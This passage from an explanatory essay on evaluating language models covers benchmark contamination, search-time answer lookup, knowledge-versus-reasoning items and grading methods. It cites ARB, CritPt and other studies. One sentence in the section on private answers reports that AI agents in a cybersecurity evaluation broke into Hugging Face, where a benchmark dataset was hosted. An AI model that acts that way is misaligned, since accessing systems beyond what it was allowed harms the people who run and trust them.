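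They also looked for signs of memorisation in the models' answers. In one physics problem, a cylindrical capacitor of length L has an inner wire of radius a and an outer shell of radius b, with a material of dielectric constant ε between them. The reference answer for its capacitance is

C = 2πεL / ln(b/a)

Gpt-3.5-turbo gave this formula, but its reasoning was wrong. GPT-4 started from Gauss's law and derived a formula with an extra factor of ε₀, the permittivity of empty space. Sawada and colleagues concluded that gpt-3.5-turbo had apparently memorised the answer, while GPT-4 had followed its own reasoning to a slightly wrong result.

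The example is weak evidence of contamination. The printed response from gpt-3.5-turbo states the formula without deriving it, so it contains no wrong reasoning. The formula is a standard textbook result, so the model could have learned it without seeing this problem. GPT-4's extra factor may not be a mistake. Physicists commonly use "dielectric constant" for the ratio of a material's permittivity to that of empty space, and under that definition ε₀ belongs in the answer.

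Human marking of GPT-4's work gives a better hint of memorisation. On the physics problems with symbolic answers, 28% of its final answers were correct, but only 12% of its solutions had correct reasoning throughout. Sawada and colleagues think some kind of memorisation probably explains the difference, though not necessarily from the same books. There were only 18 such problems without images, so the gap is about three problems.

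### Testing for contamination

The most direct test is to look for the items in the training data. Outsiders rarely have access to that data, so *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) searched the web instead. It looked up questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks with Bing, then checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. It found between 1% and 47% of the items, depending on the benchmark.

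Finding an item online doesn't show that it raised a model's score. The models were significantly more accurate on contaminated items in ARC and HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference on MMLU. The method also misses books and private collections, which are the most likely sources of leaks for a benchmark like ARB.

Another test uses dates, since a model can't have trained on something that didn't exist when its developers finished collecting data. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) builds questions from facts that changed before and after each model's cutoff date, in two-month intervals, so that researchers can see whether accuracy falls at the cutoff. This works well for facts about the world, but mathematics problems don't come with such dates, and problems written next year may be harder or easier than this year's.

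The *Nature* paper on Humanity's Last Exam uses dates more simply. It separately groups models released after the questions became public, which warns readers of possible exposure. OpenAI's o1, released before the questions, scored 8.0%, and GPT-5, released after them, scored 25.3%. GPT-5 is a stronger model and its developers also had access to the questions, so readers can't tell from the two scores how much of the rise came from exposure.

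Researchers can learn more by changing the problems. In the capacitor problem, for example, the material could fill only the space between the inner wire and some radius c, leaving the rest empty. If ε now stands for the material's permittivity, the answer becomes

C = 2πL / [ln(c/a)/ε + ln(b/c)/ε₀]

A model that had memorised the original formula would get the changed problem wrong, while one that could do the derivation would need only one more step. But the extra step also makes the problem harder for models that hadn't memorised the formula, so a lower score on the changed version doesn't prove memorisation.

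One solution is to compare the suspect model's drop in score on the variants with that of a model known to be uncontaminated. Suppose the suspect model scores 60% on the original problems and 45% on the variants, while the clean model scores 40% and 35%. The clean model drops 5 points and the suspect model 15, which leaves 10 points that the variants' greater difficulty doesn't explain. This estimate assumes that the added difficulty affects both models equally.

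*JudgeAgent* (2025) made the comparison cleaner by deliberately training models on benchmark questions. It measured each model's accuracy on those questions, and on new questions that extended them, before and after the training. Accuracy on the original questions rose notably across several models and benchmarks, most of all on MultiHop-RAG, which tests combining information from several documents. Accuracy on the extended questions rose much less. Since each model served as its own baseline, a difference in difficulty between the two sets can't easily explain the result. Training on test questions can therefore raise a score much more than it raises the underlying skill. The experiment doesn't show how often commercial models benefit in this way, because few developers train on a benchmark so directly.

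Contamination also doesn't appear to be the main reason for today's high scores. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists correct several physics benchmarks, then tested new models on the problems they kept. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol averaged between 90% and 95% on three benchmarks drawn from public material. It still averaged 87% on CMT-Benchmark and 87.5% on CritPt, whose official solutions aren't public. The benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the gap of a few points doesn't measure contamination, but the model can't have reached 87.5% on CritPt by memorising unreleased solutions.

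### Answers that models find during the test

Keeping an item out of the training data doesn't help if a model can look it up during the test. Many models now work as agents that search the web and open pages, and an agent given a hard question may find the benchmark's own page with the answer on it. Han and colleagues named this "search-time contamination" in 2025.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) found search-time contamination to some degree in every benchmark it tested. The worst case was MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, where agents could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions from the web. An agent that copies a retrieved answer hasn't shown that it could answer a similar question from a patient or colleague.

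Banning web search is one response, but it changes what the test measures, since professionals use search in their work. A less restrictive option is to let agents search inside a sandbox, a closed environment that blocks pages containing the benchmark. Researchers can also publish a log of each agent's searches and the pages it opened, so others can spot a copied answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* recommends both measures, along with private or newly generated questions.

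Builders can also remove searchable questions before anyone takes the test. For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues flagged each question that a model answered correctly with search but incorrectly without it. They checked the flagged questions by hand and removed those with easily found answers. Leading models scored about the same afterwards, which suggests that these questions hadn't inflated their scores much. The procedure can't catch answers that appear online later, though, and publishing the benchmark puts all the answers online.

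In CritPt's first tests, web search raised GPT-5's score only slightly. The model solved 10.6% of the challenges when it could run code and 12.6% when it could also search the web. With five attempts at each of 70 challenges, the difference is about seven correct answers in 350. On the published quantum-computing example, GPT-5 succeeded in four of five attempts without search and two of five with it. Zhu and colleagues designed the problems so that searching would turn up methods and background but no answers, and these results are consistent with that.

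### Private answers and outside scrutiny

No remedy prevents every kind of contamination, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies the kinds by the remedy each one defeats. Keeping the answers private comes closest to a general solution. Zhu and colleagues published the text of all their challenges but kept 70 of the 71 solutions on a grading server. Developers submit answers to all 70 and see only the share they got right. Each account can make at most ten submissions a day.

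Even this arrangement reveals some correct answers. A developer could submit a full set of answers, then resubmit it 70 times, each time replacing a different answer with a wrong one. If the score fell by one-seventieth, the replaced answer was correct. This would take about eight days with one account, and the developer could then train on the correct answers.

The server also has to be secure. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, where Pan and colleagues had posted their dataset. Builders who keep answers private now have to consider both the models being tested and their developers as possible intruders.

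The larger drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't correct the answer key. Ansari and colleagues didn't have CritPt's official solutions, so their physicists had to derive the answers themselves, and they had the people and expertise for only 56 of the 70 challenges. Using those answers and the original problem statements, they measured an average accuracy of 82.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis, which uses the official grading system, had reported 32.3% on the full set. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, but outsiders can't trace the gap to particular answers without the official solutions or the result for each challenge.

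CMT-Benchmark was easier to repair because its problems and answers were public. The same team corrected 29 of the 50 problems, dropped one and left the other 20 unchanged. Anyone can now inspect and dispute the changes, but future models may train on the corrected answers.

Phan and colleagues compromised by publishing 2,500 questions and keeping others private, including a second private set drawn from late contributions. If a model does much better on the public questions than on private ones of equal difficulty, its developers have probably trained it on the public set or tuned it to that set. This comparison needs a fairly large private set. With 500 private questions and an accuracy of about 50%, the standard error of the difference is around 2.4 points, so a gap of less than about 5 points could easily be chance.

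For expert-level problems, this compromise is better than keeping everything private. The audits found so many defects that an answer key doesn't deserve much trust if nobody outside the project can examine it, even if no model has seen it. A private set can still have outside reviewers if they agree to keep the answers confidential. Builders could also publish private items after a fixed period and replace them with new ones, so that outsiders could check old scores. Replacing items is affordable at GPQA's prices, but much less so when each problem takes 40 hours.

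## Symbolic problems and knowledge problems

The cylindrical capacitor item can test memory in a model that has memorised the formula, and derivation in a model that must work through several steps of physics to answer it. Builders can't control what a model remembers, but they can choose items that depend mainly on memory or mainly on derivation.

In a symbolic item, such as the capacitor problem, the solver must derive a formula. In a numerical item, the derivation ends in a number, and in a proof item, the answer is the argument itself. A knowledge item mainly requires knowing a fact, rule or concept, which the solver then applies in a few steps.

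*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes retrieval from reasoning by how much work it takes to get from the available information to the answer. Retrieval uses recalled information with little or no change, while reasoning combines or transforms it, for example by inference, calculation or comparison. The paper treats the two as ends of a continuum because most problems need some of both.

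One MMLU question near the knowledge end describes a fallacy and asks for its name, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*. As *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes, someone who has never seen the term typically can't work it out from the question. The beta-decay problem is near the other end because it needs only first-year formulas and the difficulty is in using them. A rough way to place an item is to imagine giving the solver the relevant textbook page, which would make a knowledge item easy but leave a derivation hard.

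### Demand and answer format

An item's answer format does not determine what the item demands. The beta-decay problem would need the same derivation if it offered the options 1, 3/2, 2 and 3, and an examiner could ask the radioactive-thymine question without options. In ARB, however, each kind of problem always has the same answer format.

| Items in ARB, July 2023 | Multiple choice | Open answer |
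|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and physics | 0 | 234 |
| Law and MCAT | 973 | 0 |

If a model does better in law than in mathematics, ARB can't show whether the cause is the type of problem (symbolic or knowledge), the answer format or the field. To separate these causes, a benchmark builder would have to add the two missing combinations, which are multiple-choice symbolic problems and open-response knowledge problems.

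Other studies suggest that question format affects accuracy considerably. Wang and colleagues tested six models on SciQ, a set of short science questions that they class as mainly knowledge. When they replaced the correct option with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply in all six. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option made little difference. A model that had worked out the answer independently should have chosen "none of the above" when that answer was missing, although some of the fall may come from a bias against choosing that option.

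*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect. A model may have learned that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Such reversed questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer, but not when it could pick from a list. Scores on ARB's law and MCAT questions would probably have been lower if models had to write their own answers, even though the questions would have required the same facts and rules.

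### Three items and GPT-4's mistakes

Sawada and colleagues printed GPT-4's complete responses to several items. One asks for the integral

I = ∫₀^π x sin x / (1 + sin²x) dx

The awkward part is the factor x, and symmetry removes it. Replacing x with π − x leaves sin x unchanged and turns the factor x into π − x. Adding the two versions of the integral gives

2I = π ∫₀^π sin x / (1 + sin²x) dx

The substitution t = cos x then turns 1 + sin²x into 2 − t², so

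I = (π/2) ∫₋₁¹ dt / (2 − t²) = (π/√2) ln(1 + √2) ≈ 1.958

GPT-4 tried integration by parts, which requires an antiderivative of sin x / (1 + sin²x). It set t = sin x and integrated t / (1 + t²) with respect to t, but did not convert dx into dt. The result, ½ ln(1 + sin²x), is wrong because differentiating it produces an extra factor of cos x. The remaining step was to integrate −½ ln(1 + sin²x), which GPT-4's output described as a numerical evaluation, giving −1.9348.

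That answer can't be right, since the original integrand is never negative between 0 and π. It also doesn't match the value of GPT-4's own final integral, which is about −0.591. Sawada and colleagues often saw this pattern in the numerical items, where the response does some formal manipulation that doesn't simplify the problem, then gives a number without showing the calculation. ARB counts the integral as a numerical item, although its answer key is an exact expression.

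On the thymine question, GPT-4 described DNA replication correctly but rejected the right option, that both helices are radioactive, because only one strand in each helix is. Sawada and colleagues think it confused the DNA with its strands. GPT-4 misread the option, so a textbook page on DNA replication wouldn't have helped.

In the Rolls-Royce contract problem, GPT-4 counted one of the two crossing offers as an acceptance. A textbook page would have helped, because a solver who knows that crossing offers don't make a contract needs only one more step to choose the right option, which says that no contract exists. The format may have contributed to the mistake, since one of the wrong options states the false rule outright.

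The thymine and contract questions are both knowledge items, but only the mistake on the contract question looks like a gap in knowledge. A low score on knowledge items is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the facts, unless someone reads the responses.

### ARB's results in 2023

The four models that Sawada and colleagues tested generally did well on law and the MCAT. They did badly on symbolic problems, which people marked by hand.

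| Model | Symbolic mathematics | Symbolic physics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 28% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 12% | 6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 3% | 6% |
| Claude v1.3 | 3% | 11% |

These sets are small, with 34 mathematics items and 18 physics items without images. One more right answer would raise a model's score by about 3 points in mathematics or 6 in physics, so only GPT-4's lead in physics is large enough to be meaningful.

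Graders read GPT-4's reasoning and recorded every kind of mistake they found. For the larger sets, they read a sample of 20 to 40 items. A response could contain several kinds of mistake, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Item type | Right answer | Right reasoning | Logical error or invented fact | Wrong approach | Arithmetic mistake | Misread problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, numerical | 3% | 3% | 88% | 25% | 48% | 0% |
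| Mathematics, symbolic | 16% | 16% | 29% | 50% | 4% | 16% |
| Mathematics, proof | – | 5% | 72% | 50% | 16% | 5% |
| Physics, numerical | 6% | 6% | 53% | 80% | 6% | 0% |
| Physics, symbolic | 28% | 12% | 68% | 37% | 31% | 0% |

The 16% for symbolic mathematics differs slightly from the 18% in the first table, perhaps because the graders looked at a sample. With 20 to 40 items, a share near 50% has a standard error of 8 to 11 points, so only the large differences are worth interpreting.

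Nearly half of GPT-4's responses to numerical mathematics items contained an arithmetic mistake, compared with 4% for symbolic ones. GPT-4 had no calculator, so numerical items tested its arithmetic as well as its derivations. Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, since 88% of the same responses also contained a logical error or an invented fact. In physics, the most common error in responses to numerical items was a wrong approach. The graders may have missed some arithmetic mistakes there, because they had less reason to check the calculations once the approach was wrong.

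The graders began with separate categories for logical errors and invented facts. Although they were experts and had the full solution in front of them, they often couldn't tell whether a false statement came from a failure of reasoning or of knowledge, so they merged the two categories. For example, if a model wrongly writes that one property implies another, it may have misremembered a theorem or made a bad inference, and the text looks the same either way.

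A model can also reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. In symbolic physics, 28% of answers were right, but only 12% of the reasoning was. In medicine, Ferdinan and colleagues cite a diagnostic model that was 95% accurate although 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect. Grading only the final answer therefore gives credit for some answers that the model did not correctly derive.

### Supplying the missing facts

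One way to separate the two demands is to give the model the facts and see how much its score improves. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, did this with GPQA and other science benchmarks. They had DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, solve each question and then extract general facts from its reasoning, leaving out the answer and anything specific to the question. They put these facts in front of the question and gave both to two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

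They also tested versions of both models that they had trained on worked mathematics problems, which gave the models practice in long reasoning without teaching them science. As a control, each model also received facts extracted from its own reasoning. GPQA accuracy was as follows.

| Model | With facts from its own reasoning | With facts from DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2% | 47.2% |
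| Qwen, trained on mathematics | 39.5% | 53.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama, trained on mathematics | 36.2% | 53.8% |

These small models gained more from DeepSeek-R1's facts (13 to 18 points) than from reasoning training (5 to 10 points). The two gains largely add up, since the training helped about as much or more when the models already had the facts.

GPQA tests reasoning as well as knowledge, since the trained models improved on it without learning any science. The blog From the New World argues that GPQA tests narrow expertise and shouldn't be called a reasoning benchmark, because its builders wanted questions that clever people from other fields would fail. The large gain from facts supports part of this argument.

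The experiment probably overstates the role of knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 chose the facts after working through the problem, and choosing the relevant facts is part of solving it. Giving a student the three relevant theorems, for example, also gives them a plan. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these scores don't show whether a model lacked a fact or had it but didn't recall it.

To investigate this, they turned the facts from the mathematics-trained Qwen's GPQA reasoning into direct questions. The original Qwen answered 72.3% of them correctly and the trained version 73.0%, so the training had added almost no knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, the original model's accuracy rose to 63.7% when it was given facts from the trained version's reasoning, compared with 59.0% when it was given facts from its own. The original model could apparently recall much of what it needed when asked directly, but didn't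 recall it while solving the problems.

### Labelling the items

Labelling each item by its main demand takes less work, because the same labels work for any model. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to sort questions from 11 biomedical benchmarks into reasoning-heavy and knowledge-heavy. It labelled only 32.8% of them reasoning-heavy. The models tested did worse on those questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, scored 68.9% on them and 77.0% on the knowledge-heavy ones.

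The labels are less reliable than these figures suggest. On 100 test questions, the classifier agreed with the reference labels 81% of the time, a medical expert 79%, and a rule based only on word count 72%. Reasoning-heavy questions tend to be long descriptions of patients, so some of the difference in scores may come from length.

The reference labels came from *MedXpertQA*, a medical benchmark whose questions were sorted by GPT-4o. According to *MedXpertQA* (2025), reviewers found wrong labels on 28 of 490 text questions (about 6%) and 11 of 400 questions with images (about 3%). The expert who labelled questions independently disagreed with GPT-4o's labels far more often. The samples differ, but reviewers who see a label first are probably also more likely to accept it when it is borderline.

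An example from Thapa and colleagues shows why independent labels differ. A mechanic repairing a tractor becomes short of breath, with contracted pupils, sweating and wheezing, and the question asks for the best treatment. They present it as a reasoning-heavy question, and a medical student might reason from the symptoms to pesticide poisoning and then to atropine. An emergency doctor may recognise the pattern at once, so for that doctor the question tests knowledge.

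*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scored each step of a response instead of labelling the question. It checked the step's stated fact against medical textbooks and measured how much the step raised a model's confidence in the right answer. On four of five medical benchmarks, accuracy followed the correctness of the facts more closely than the usefulness of the steps. On PubMedQA, accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with correctness and 0.47 with usefulness. These results come from a few variants of 7-billion-parameter models, so they are only suggestive. They don't contradict Thapa and colleagues' result, because reasoning-heavy questions can be harder for every model while differences between models come mostly from knowledge.

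Li and colleagues used a third method, sorting questions by how models performed on them. They ran o3-mini and o4-mini on 15,567 science questions with low and high reasoning effort, then kept the 1,260 that at least one of the models got wrong with low effort and right with high effort. GPT-5, which was not used in the selection, gained 3 points from high effort on the full set and 12 on the selected questions. People who checked a sample of the low-effort failures attributed 90% to insufficient reasoning and the rest to missing knowledge.

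### When remembering takes reasoning

That selection assumes that extra reasoning helps with derivation but not with memory. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) show in *Thinking to Recall* that it helps with both. They tested three models with reasoning switched on and off, using short factual questions, about 90% of which needed only a single step. Reasoning improved the results for all three models. It didn't help more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones, although few questions were complex.

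They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The extra computation evidently helped even though the text was meaningless. Real reasoning helped more, mainly because the model wrote down related facts that led it to the answer.

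The effect of a prompt to think step by step also depends on what a model does without it. Wang and colleagues found that such a prompt raised reasoning scores in 14 of 16 open models, with no statistically significant change in knowledge scores. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in models already trained to reason, where a similar prompt added about a point on factual questions and nothing on the mathematics benchmark MATH. A plausible explanation is that these models already reason at length about mathematics but not about facts. A higher score with reasoning is therefore not enough to classify an item as a reasoning problem.

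Models' internal states provide some evidence of a difference between symbolic and knowledge problems. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the right option from a model's internal state before it had written anything. With Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier beat always guessing the most common letter by 69 points on SciQ but by only 11 on MathQA, as one would expect if the model still had to work out the MathQA answers. The other two benchmarks differed much less, with a margin of 22 points on a biomedical one and 18 on a logic one.

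Together, these studies support sorting items roughly by how much knowledge or reasoning they demand, but not treating the two as separate abilities that subscores could measure. Benchmark builders can learn more about why a model fails by running each item twice, with and without the relevant facts in the prompt.

### Law as a symbolic field

ARB's law items are knowledge items because they are bar-exam questions, but other legal questions need not be. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) is a legal benchmark whose prompts contain the relevant rules, and the task is to apply them. It concerns people who file for bankruptcy in the United States and want to keep as much of their property as possible. Federal and state laws list the kinds of property that creditors can't take, usually up to a dollar limit.

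Suppose one rule protects up to $4,450 in a single vehicle and another protects up to $1,500 in any property. Someone owns a car worth $6,000 and a motorbike worth $4,000.

- Using the vehicle rule on the motorbike protects it completely. The general rule then protects $1,500 of the car, which leaves $4,500 exposed.
- Using both rules on the car protects $5,950 of its value. That leaves $50 of the car and the whole motorbike exposed, or $4,050 in total.

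The second choice is better by $450. With eight possessions and rules that exclude one another or share a limit, the choice becomes an optimisation problem. The solver must also work out which state's laws apply, which depends on where the person lived in the 730 days before filing.

Legal experts translated the statutes of five states and the federal government into a form a program can process, and labelled over 500 possessions with the rules that could cover them. The program generates cases and computes the best solution to each by searching the legally valid allocations. Servantez and colleagues used it to make 9,765 problems at several levels of difficulty and tested 13 models. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of the items a model listed that were correct with the share of all correct items that it listed. A perfect score is 1.

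On the task of finding the best allocation, GPT-5 scored 0.93 at the basic level, 0.74 at the intermediate level and 0.40 at the advanced level. No model exceeded 0.63 on any advanced task. Increasing the number of possessions alone from two to eight lowered GPT-5's score by only 0.03. Longer residence histories lowered scores more. The reasoning models were almost perfect with one home but lost at least 0.145 when the number of homes rose from three to four. The advanced level combines several such complications, and that combination seems to cause most of the difficulty.

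Servantez and colleagues also ran a version of the facts-in-the-prompt experiment, giving models correct solutions to earlier steps. This usually helped, but on one task, calculating the total value left exposed, four of six reasoning models did worse. The researchers suggest that training rewards these models for reasoning from beginning to end and leaves them less able to continue from someone else's partial solution. If so, when supplied facts don't improve a model's answers, that doesn't prove the model already knew them.

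The benchmark covers only the part of law that a program can decide. It leaves out standards such as whether an item is "reasonably necessary". Recalling a rule is not enough to judge what is reasonable, and the answer can't be derived.

### Which kind is hard now

In 2023, derivation was clearly the weak point, at least with open answers, and GPT-4 solved only 28% of ARB's symbolic physics items. Derivation is no longer the weak point on short, self-contained problems. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 87.5% on the CritPt problems that Ansari and colleagues kept. In medicine, the gap between knowledge-heavy and reasoning-heavy questions was already narrowing in Thapa and colleagues' 2025 results, from 14.5 points for GPT-4o to 11 for DeepSeek-R1 and 8 for o4-mini.

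Language models have less trouble with facts than they used to, but their recall is still unreliable. Calderon and colleagues tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when shown the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that the models couldn't recall directly, so they still couldn't recall very roughly 10–20% of the facts. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Models with web search can look up what they can't recall, so this weakness matters most in tests that forbid searching.

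Derivations that combine many interacting rules may still be hard for language models. OpenExempt's advanced level was hard for the models of 2025, but the newest model tested was GPT-5, which also solved only about a tenth of CritPt's challenges. Later models score far higher on CritPt, so OpenExempt's scores may be just as out of date.

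## Answer formats and grading

A few lines of code can grade ARB's 627 law items, but people had to grade its symbolic items and proofs by hand. This is because a letter is the easiest kind of answer to check, followed by a number, a formula, and a proof. The format also affects whether graders are more likely to reject right answers or accept wrong ones.

### Multiple choice

Multiple-choice answers can be graded with few errors because the grader only compares two letters, but a correct choice is weak evidence that the solver knew the answer. A solver who can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of guessing right, twice the chance of a blind guess. The usual correction for guessing (see "What a score below half shows") assumes blind guesses, so it does not remove this advantage from the score.

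Solvers can even use elimination in place of a derivation. Suppose the beta-decay problem offered the ratios 1, 3/2, 2 and 3 as choices. The decay doubles the electron's negative potential energy but not its positive kinetic energy, so the total must more than double. Only 3 is above 2, so a solver can choose it without working out the kinetic energy.

A solver can also use a list of options to catch its mistakes. GPT-4's answer of −1.9348 to the integral problem would probably have matched no option, giving it a reason to try again. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found that models typically solve the problem first without using the options, and if their result isn't on the list, they start over or examine the options one by one.

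To measure how much the options reveal about the answer, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items held out from training.

| Benchmark | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |

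MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, raising the total number of options per question from four to ten. Accuracy went up slightly when models saw only the options and not the question, even though the extra options should have made guessing much harder. Options written by a language model apparently differ from the right answer in ways that another model can learn.

These results prove that a model could get a respectable score on some of these tests from the options alone, but not that models use such shortcuts when they can read the question. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw just the options.

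Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching instead of multiple choice. The model sees the question without options and writes its own answer. A second model, given the question, the answer and the key, checks whether the answer means the same as the key, without having to solve the problem itself.

They compared grading methods with Scott's π, which measures how often two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

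π = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Here A is the share of answers on which the graders agree, E is the share expected by chance, and π is 1 when agreement is perfect. If two graders each pass 80% of answers and agree on 90%, then E = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and π is about 0.69.

The first test used the hardest problems in MATH, whose answers a rule-based program can check reliably. The table gives each method's agreement with that program on answers from Qwen2.5-7B.

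| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Standard multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 grades the free answer without the key | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) matches the free answer to the key | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 matches the free answer to the key | 0.98 |

When multiple-choice grading disagreed with the program, it had usually given credit for a problem that the model couldn't solve without options. Judging the options separately gave about 50% overall accuracy, close to answer matching's 52%, but the two methods often passed different items. A plausible average therefore doesn't guarantee that a grading method works. Having the answer key also mattered far more than the grader's size, since a tiny model with the key beat one almost 400 times larger without it.

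People graded 800 responses to MMLU-Pro questions and 800 to questions from GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. When recent models graded responses by matching them to the answer key, they agreed with a person about as well as two people agreed with each other. Without answer options, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by over 20% across the models, the best model scored 60%, and the ranking of several models changed. Grading this way cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they were given options.

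Answer matching doesn't suit every question. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the items because they had no unique answer without the options, and the remaining items were more heavily technical. The researchers also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague answers or several answers at once. ARB's law items would need particular care. In the Rolls-Royce problem, two of the four options say that no contract exists, but only one gives the right reason, so the matcher would have to check the reason as well as the verdict.

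### Numbers

For a numerical item, ARB's prompt names the unit and tells the model to leave it out. The script removes any unit that remains, then passes the answer to SymPy, a computer-algebra library. If SymPy can't read it, the answer is wrong. Otherwise, with x as the model's answer and y as the key, Sawada and colleagues print this test for a correct answer:

|x − y| / y < 0.01

For positive keys, this is the 1% tolerance described earlier. It breaks down for the rest.

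- If the key is zero, the division is undefined, and even an answer of exactly 0 can't pass.
- If the key is negative, the fraction is never positive, so every answer passes. The ground-state energy of hydrogen is −13.6 electronvolts. An answer of 1,000 gives 1,013.6 / (−13.6) ≈ −74.5, which is less than 0.01.

Writing |y| in the denominator fixes negative keys. Keys of zero also need an absolute tolerance δ, which the builder chooses for each item:

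|x − y| ≤ max(0.01 |y|, δ)

ARB's code may differ from the printed formula. The models scored so low on numerical items that they can't have gained many undeserved marks from items with negative answer keys.

No single tolerance suits all numerical items. A tolerance of 1%, for example, would wrongly accept 503 for a counting problem whose answer is 500. It could also reject a mechanics answer with correct physics that is 2% off because the solver took the acceleration of gravity as 10 instead of 9.8 m/s². Builders can avoid both problems by requiring exact integers for counts and stating which constants to use.

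A tolerance, even a sensible one, is the wrong grading rule for problems that call for an estimate. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, found 54 such problems in Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems. One asks how many positive integers up to a million are "almost-square". The exact count is 130,348, and GPT-5 estimated 143,498. The contest's rule awards 25 − 65 |A − C| / min(A, C) points for an answer A and correct count C, so this estimate would earn 18.44 points. Omni-MATH's grader compared the estimate with the exact count and gave no credit.

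### Formulas

A computer-algebra program can compare two formulas by subtracting one from the other and simplifying. If the result is zero, the formulas are equal. This works easily for sin 2x and 2 sin x cos x, but no algorithm works for every expression, so the program may fail to reduce the difference to zero even when the submitted formula is correct. Substituting several sets of numbers into both formulas and comparing the results is a useful second check.

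Correct answers can also differ in their variable names. One solver may write a solution as cos t and another as cos x, and physics answers often introduce letters that don't appear in the problem. ARB's script therefore renamed the variables to a standard set and treated two formulas as equivalent if they matched "up to a permutation of the variables".

Accepting any answer that matches the key after variables are renamed is too lenient. Swapping a and b turns a/b into b/a, so a model that inverted a ratio would pass. In the capacitor problem, where the key is C = 2πεL / ln(b/a), the same swap gives 2πεL / ln(a/b). This is the negative of the correct answer, and a capacitor like this can't have negative capacitance. A safer rule would keep every letter that the problem defines and allow renaming only for letters that the solver introduces. This flaw doesn't affect ARB's published symbolic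 scores, because people graded those answers.

Rule-based graders can also be much too strict. In one problem from the physics benchmark PHYBench, three identical balls touch one another on a smooth surface, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball of the same weight P rests on top, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope.

- Each lower ball supports a third of the weight, P/3. The centres form a regular tetrahedron, and its geometry makes the outward push on each lower ball (P/3)/√2.
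- The rope leaves each ball in two directions 60° apart, so it pulls the ball inward with a force of √3 T.
- Setting the two forces equal gives T = P/(3√6).

GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6) to a PHYBench problem whose key was √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second. PHYBench's grader, which scores an answer by its "expression edit distance" from the key, gave it zero. Substituting P = 1 would have given 0.136 for both. Ansari and colleagues reported this case in their audit, where grader errors caused most of the lost marks they examined on PHYBench and one other benchmark (see "Wrong answer keys and ill-posed problems").

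Language models can recognise equivalent formulas more flexibly, but in 2023 they weren't good at it. Sawada and colleagues had gpt-3.5-turbo compare GPT-4's symbolic answers with the reference answers. It rejected all 31 wrong answers but accepted only 7 of the 21 right ones. It often failed on formulas with more than three variables.

In that test, human graders marked 9 of 18 physics answers (50%) and 12 of 34 mathematics answers (35%) as right, whereas GPT-4 scored 28% and 18% in ARB's main results. The test allowed half credit for answers that were right up to a constant, which may explain some of the gap.

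Model graders have improved since then, and Humanity's Last Exam uses one, OpenAI's o3-mini, but they are not interchangeable. Ballon and colleagues removed unsuitable problems from Omni-MATH and had two models grade the same answers to the remaining 4,181 problems. They used Omni-Judge, which the benchmark's builders had trained for this purpose, and GPT-5 mini.

| Model tested | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
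|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

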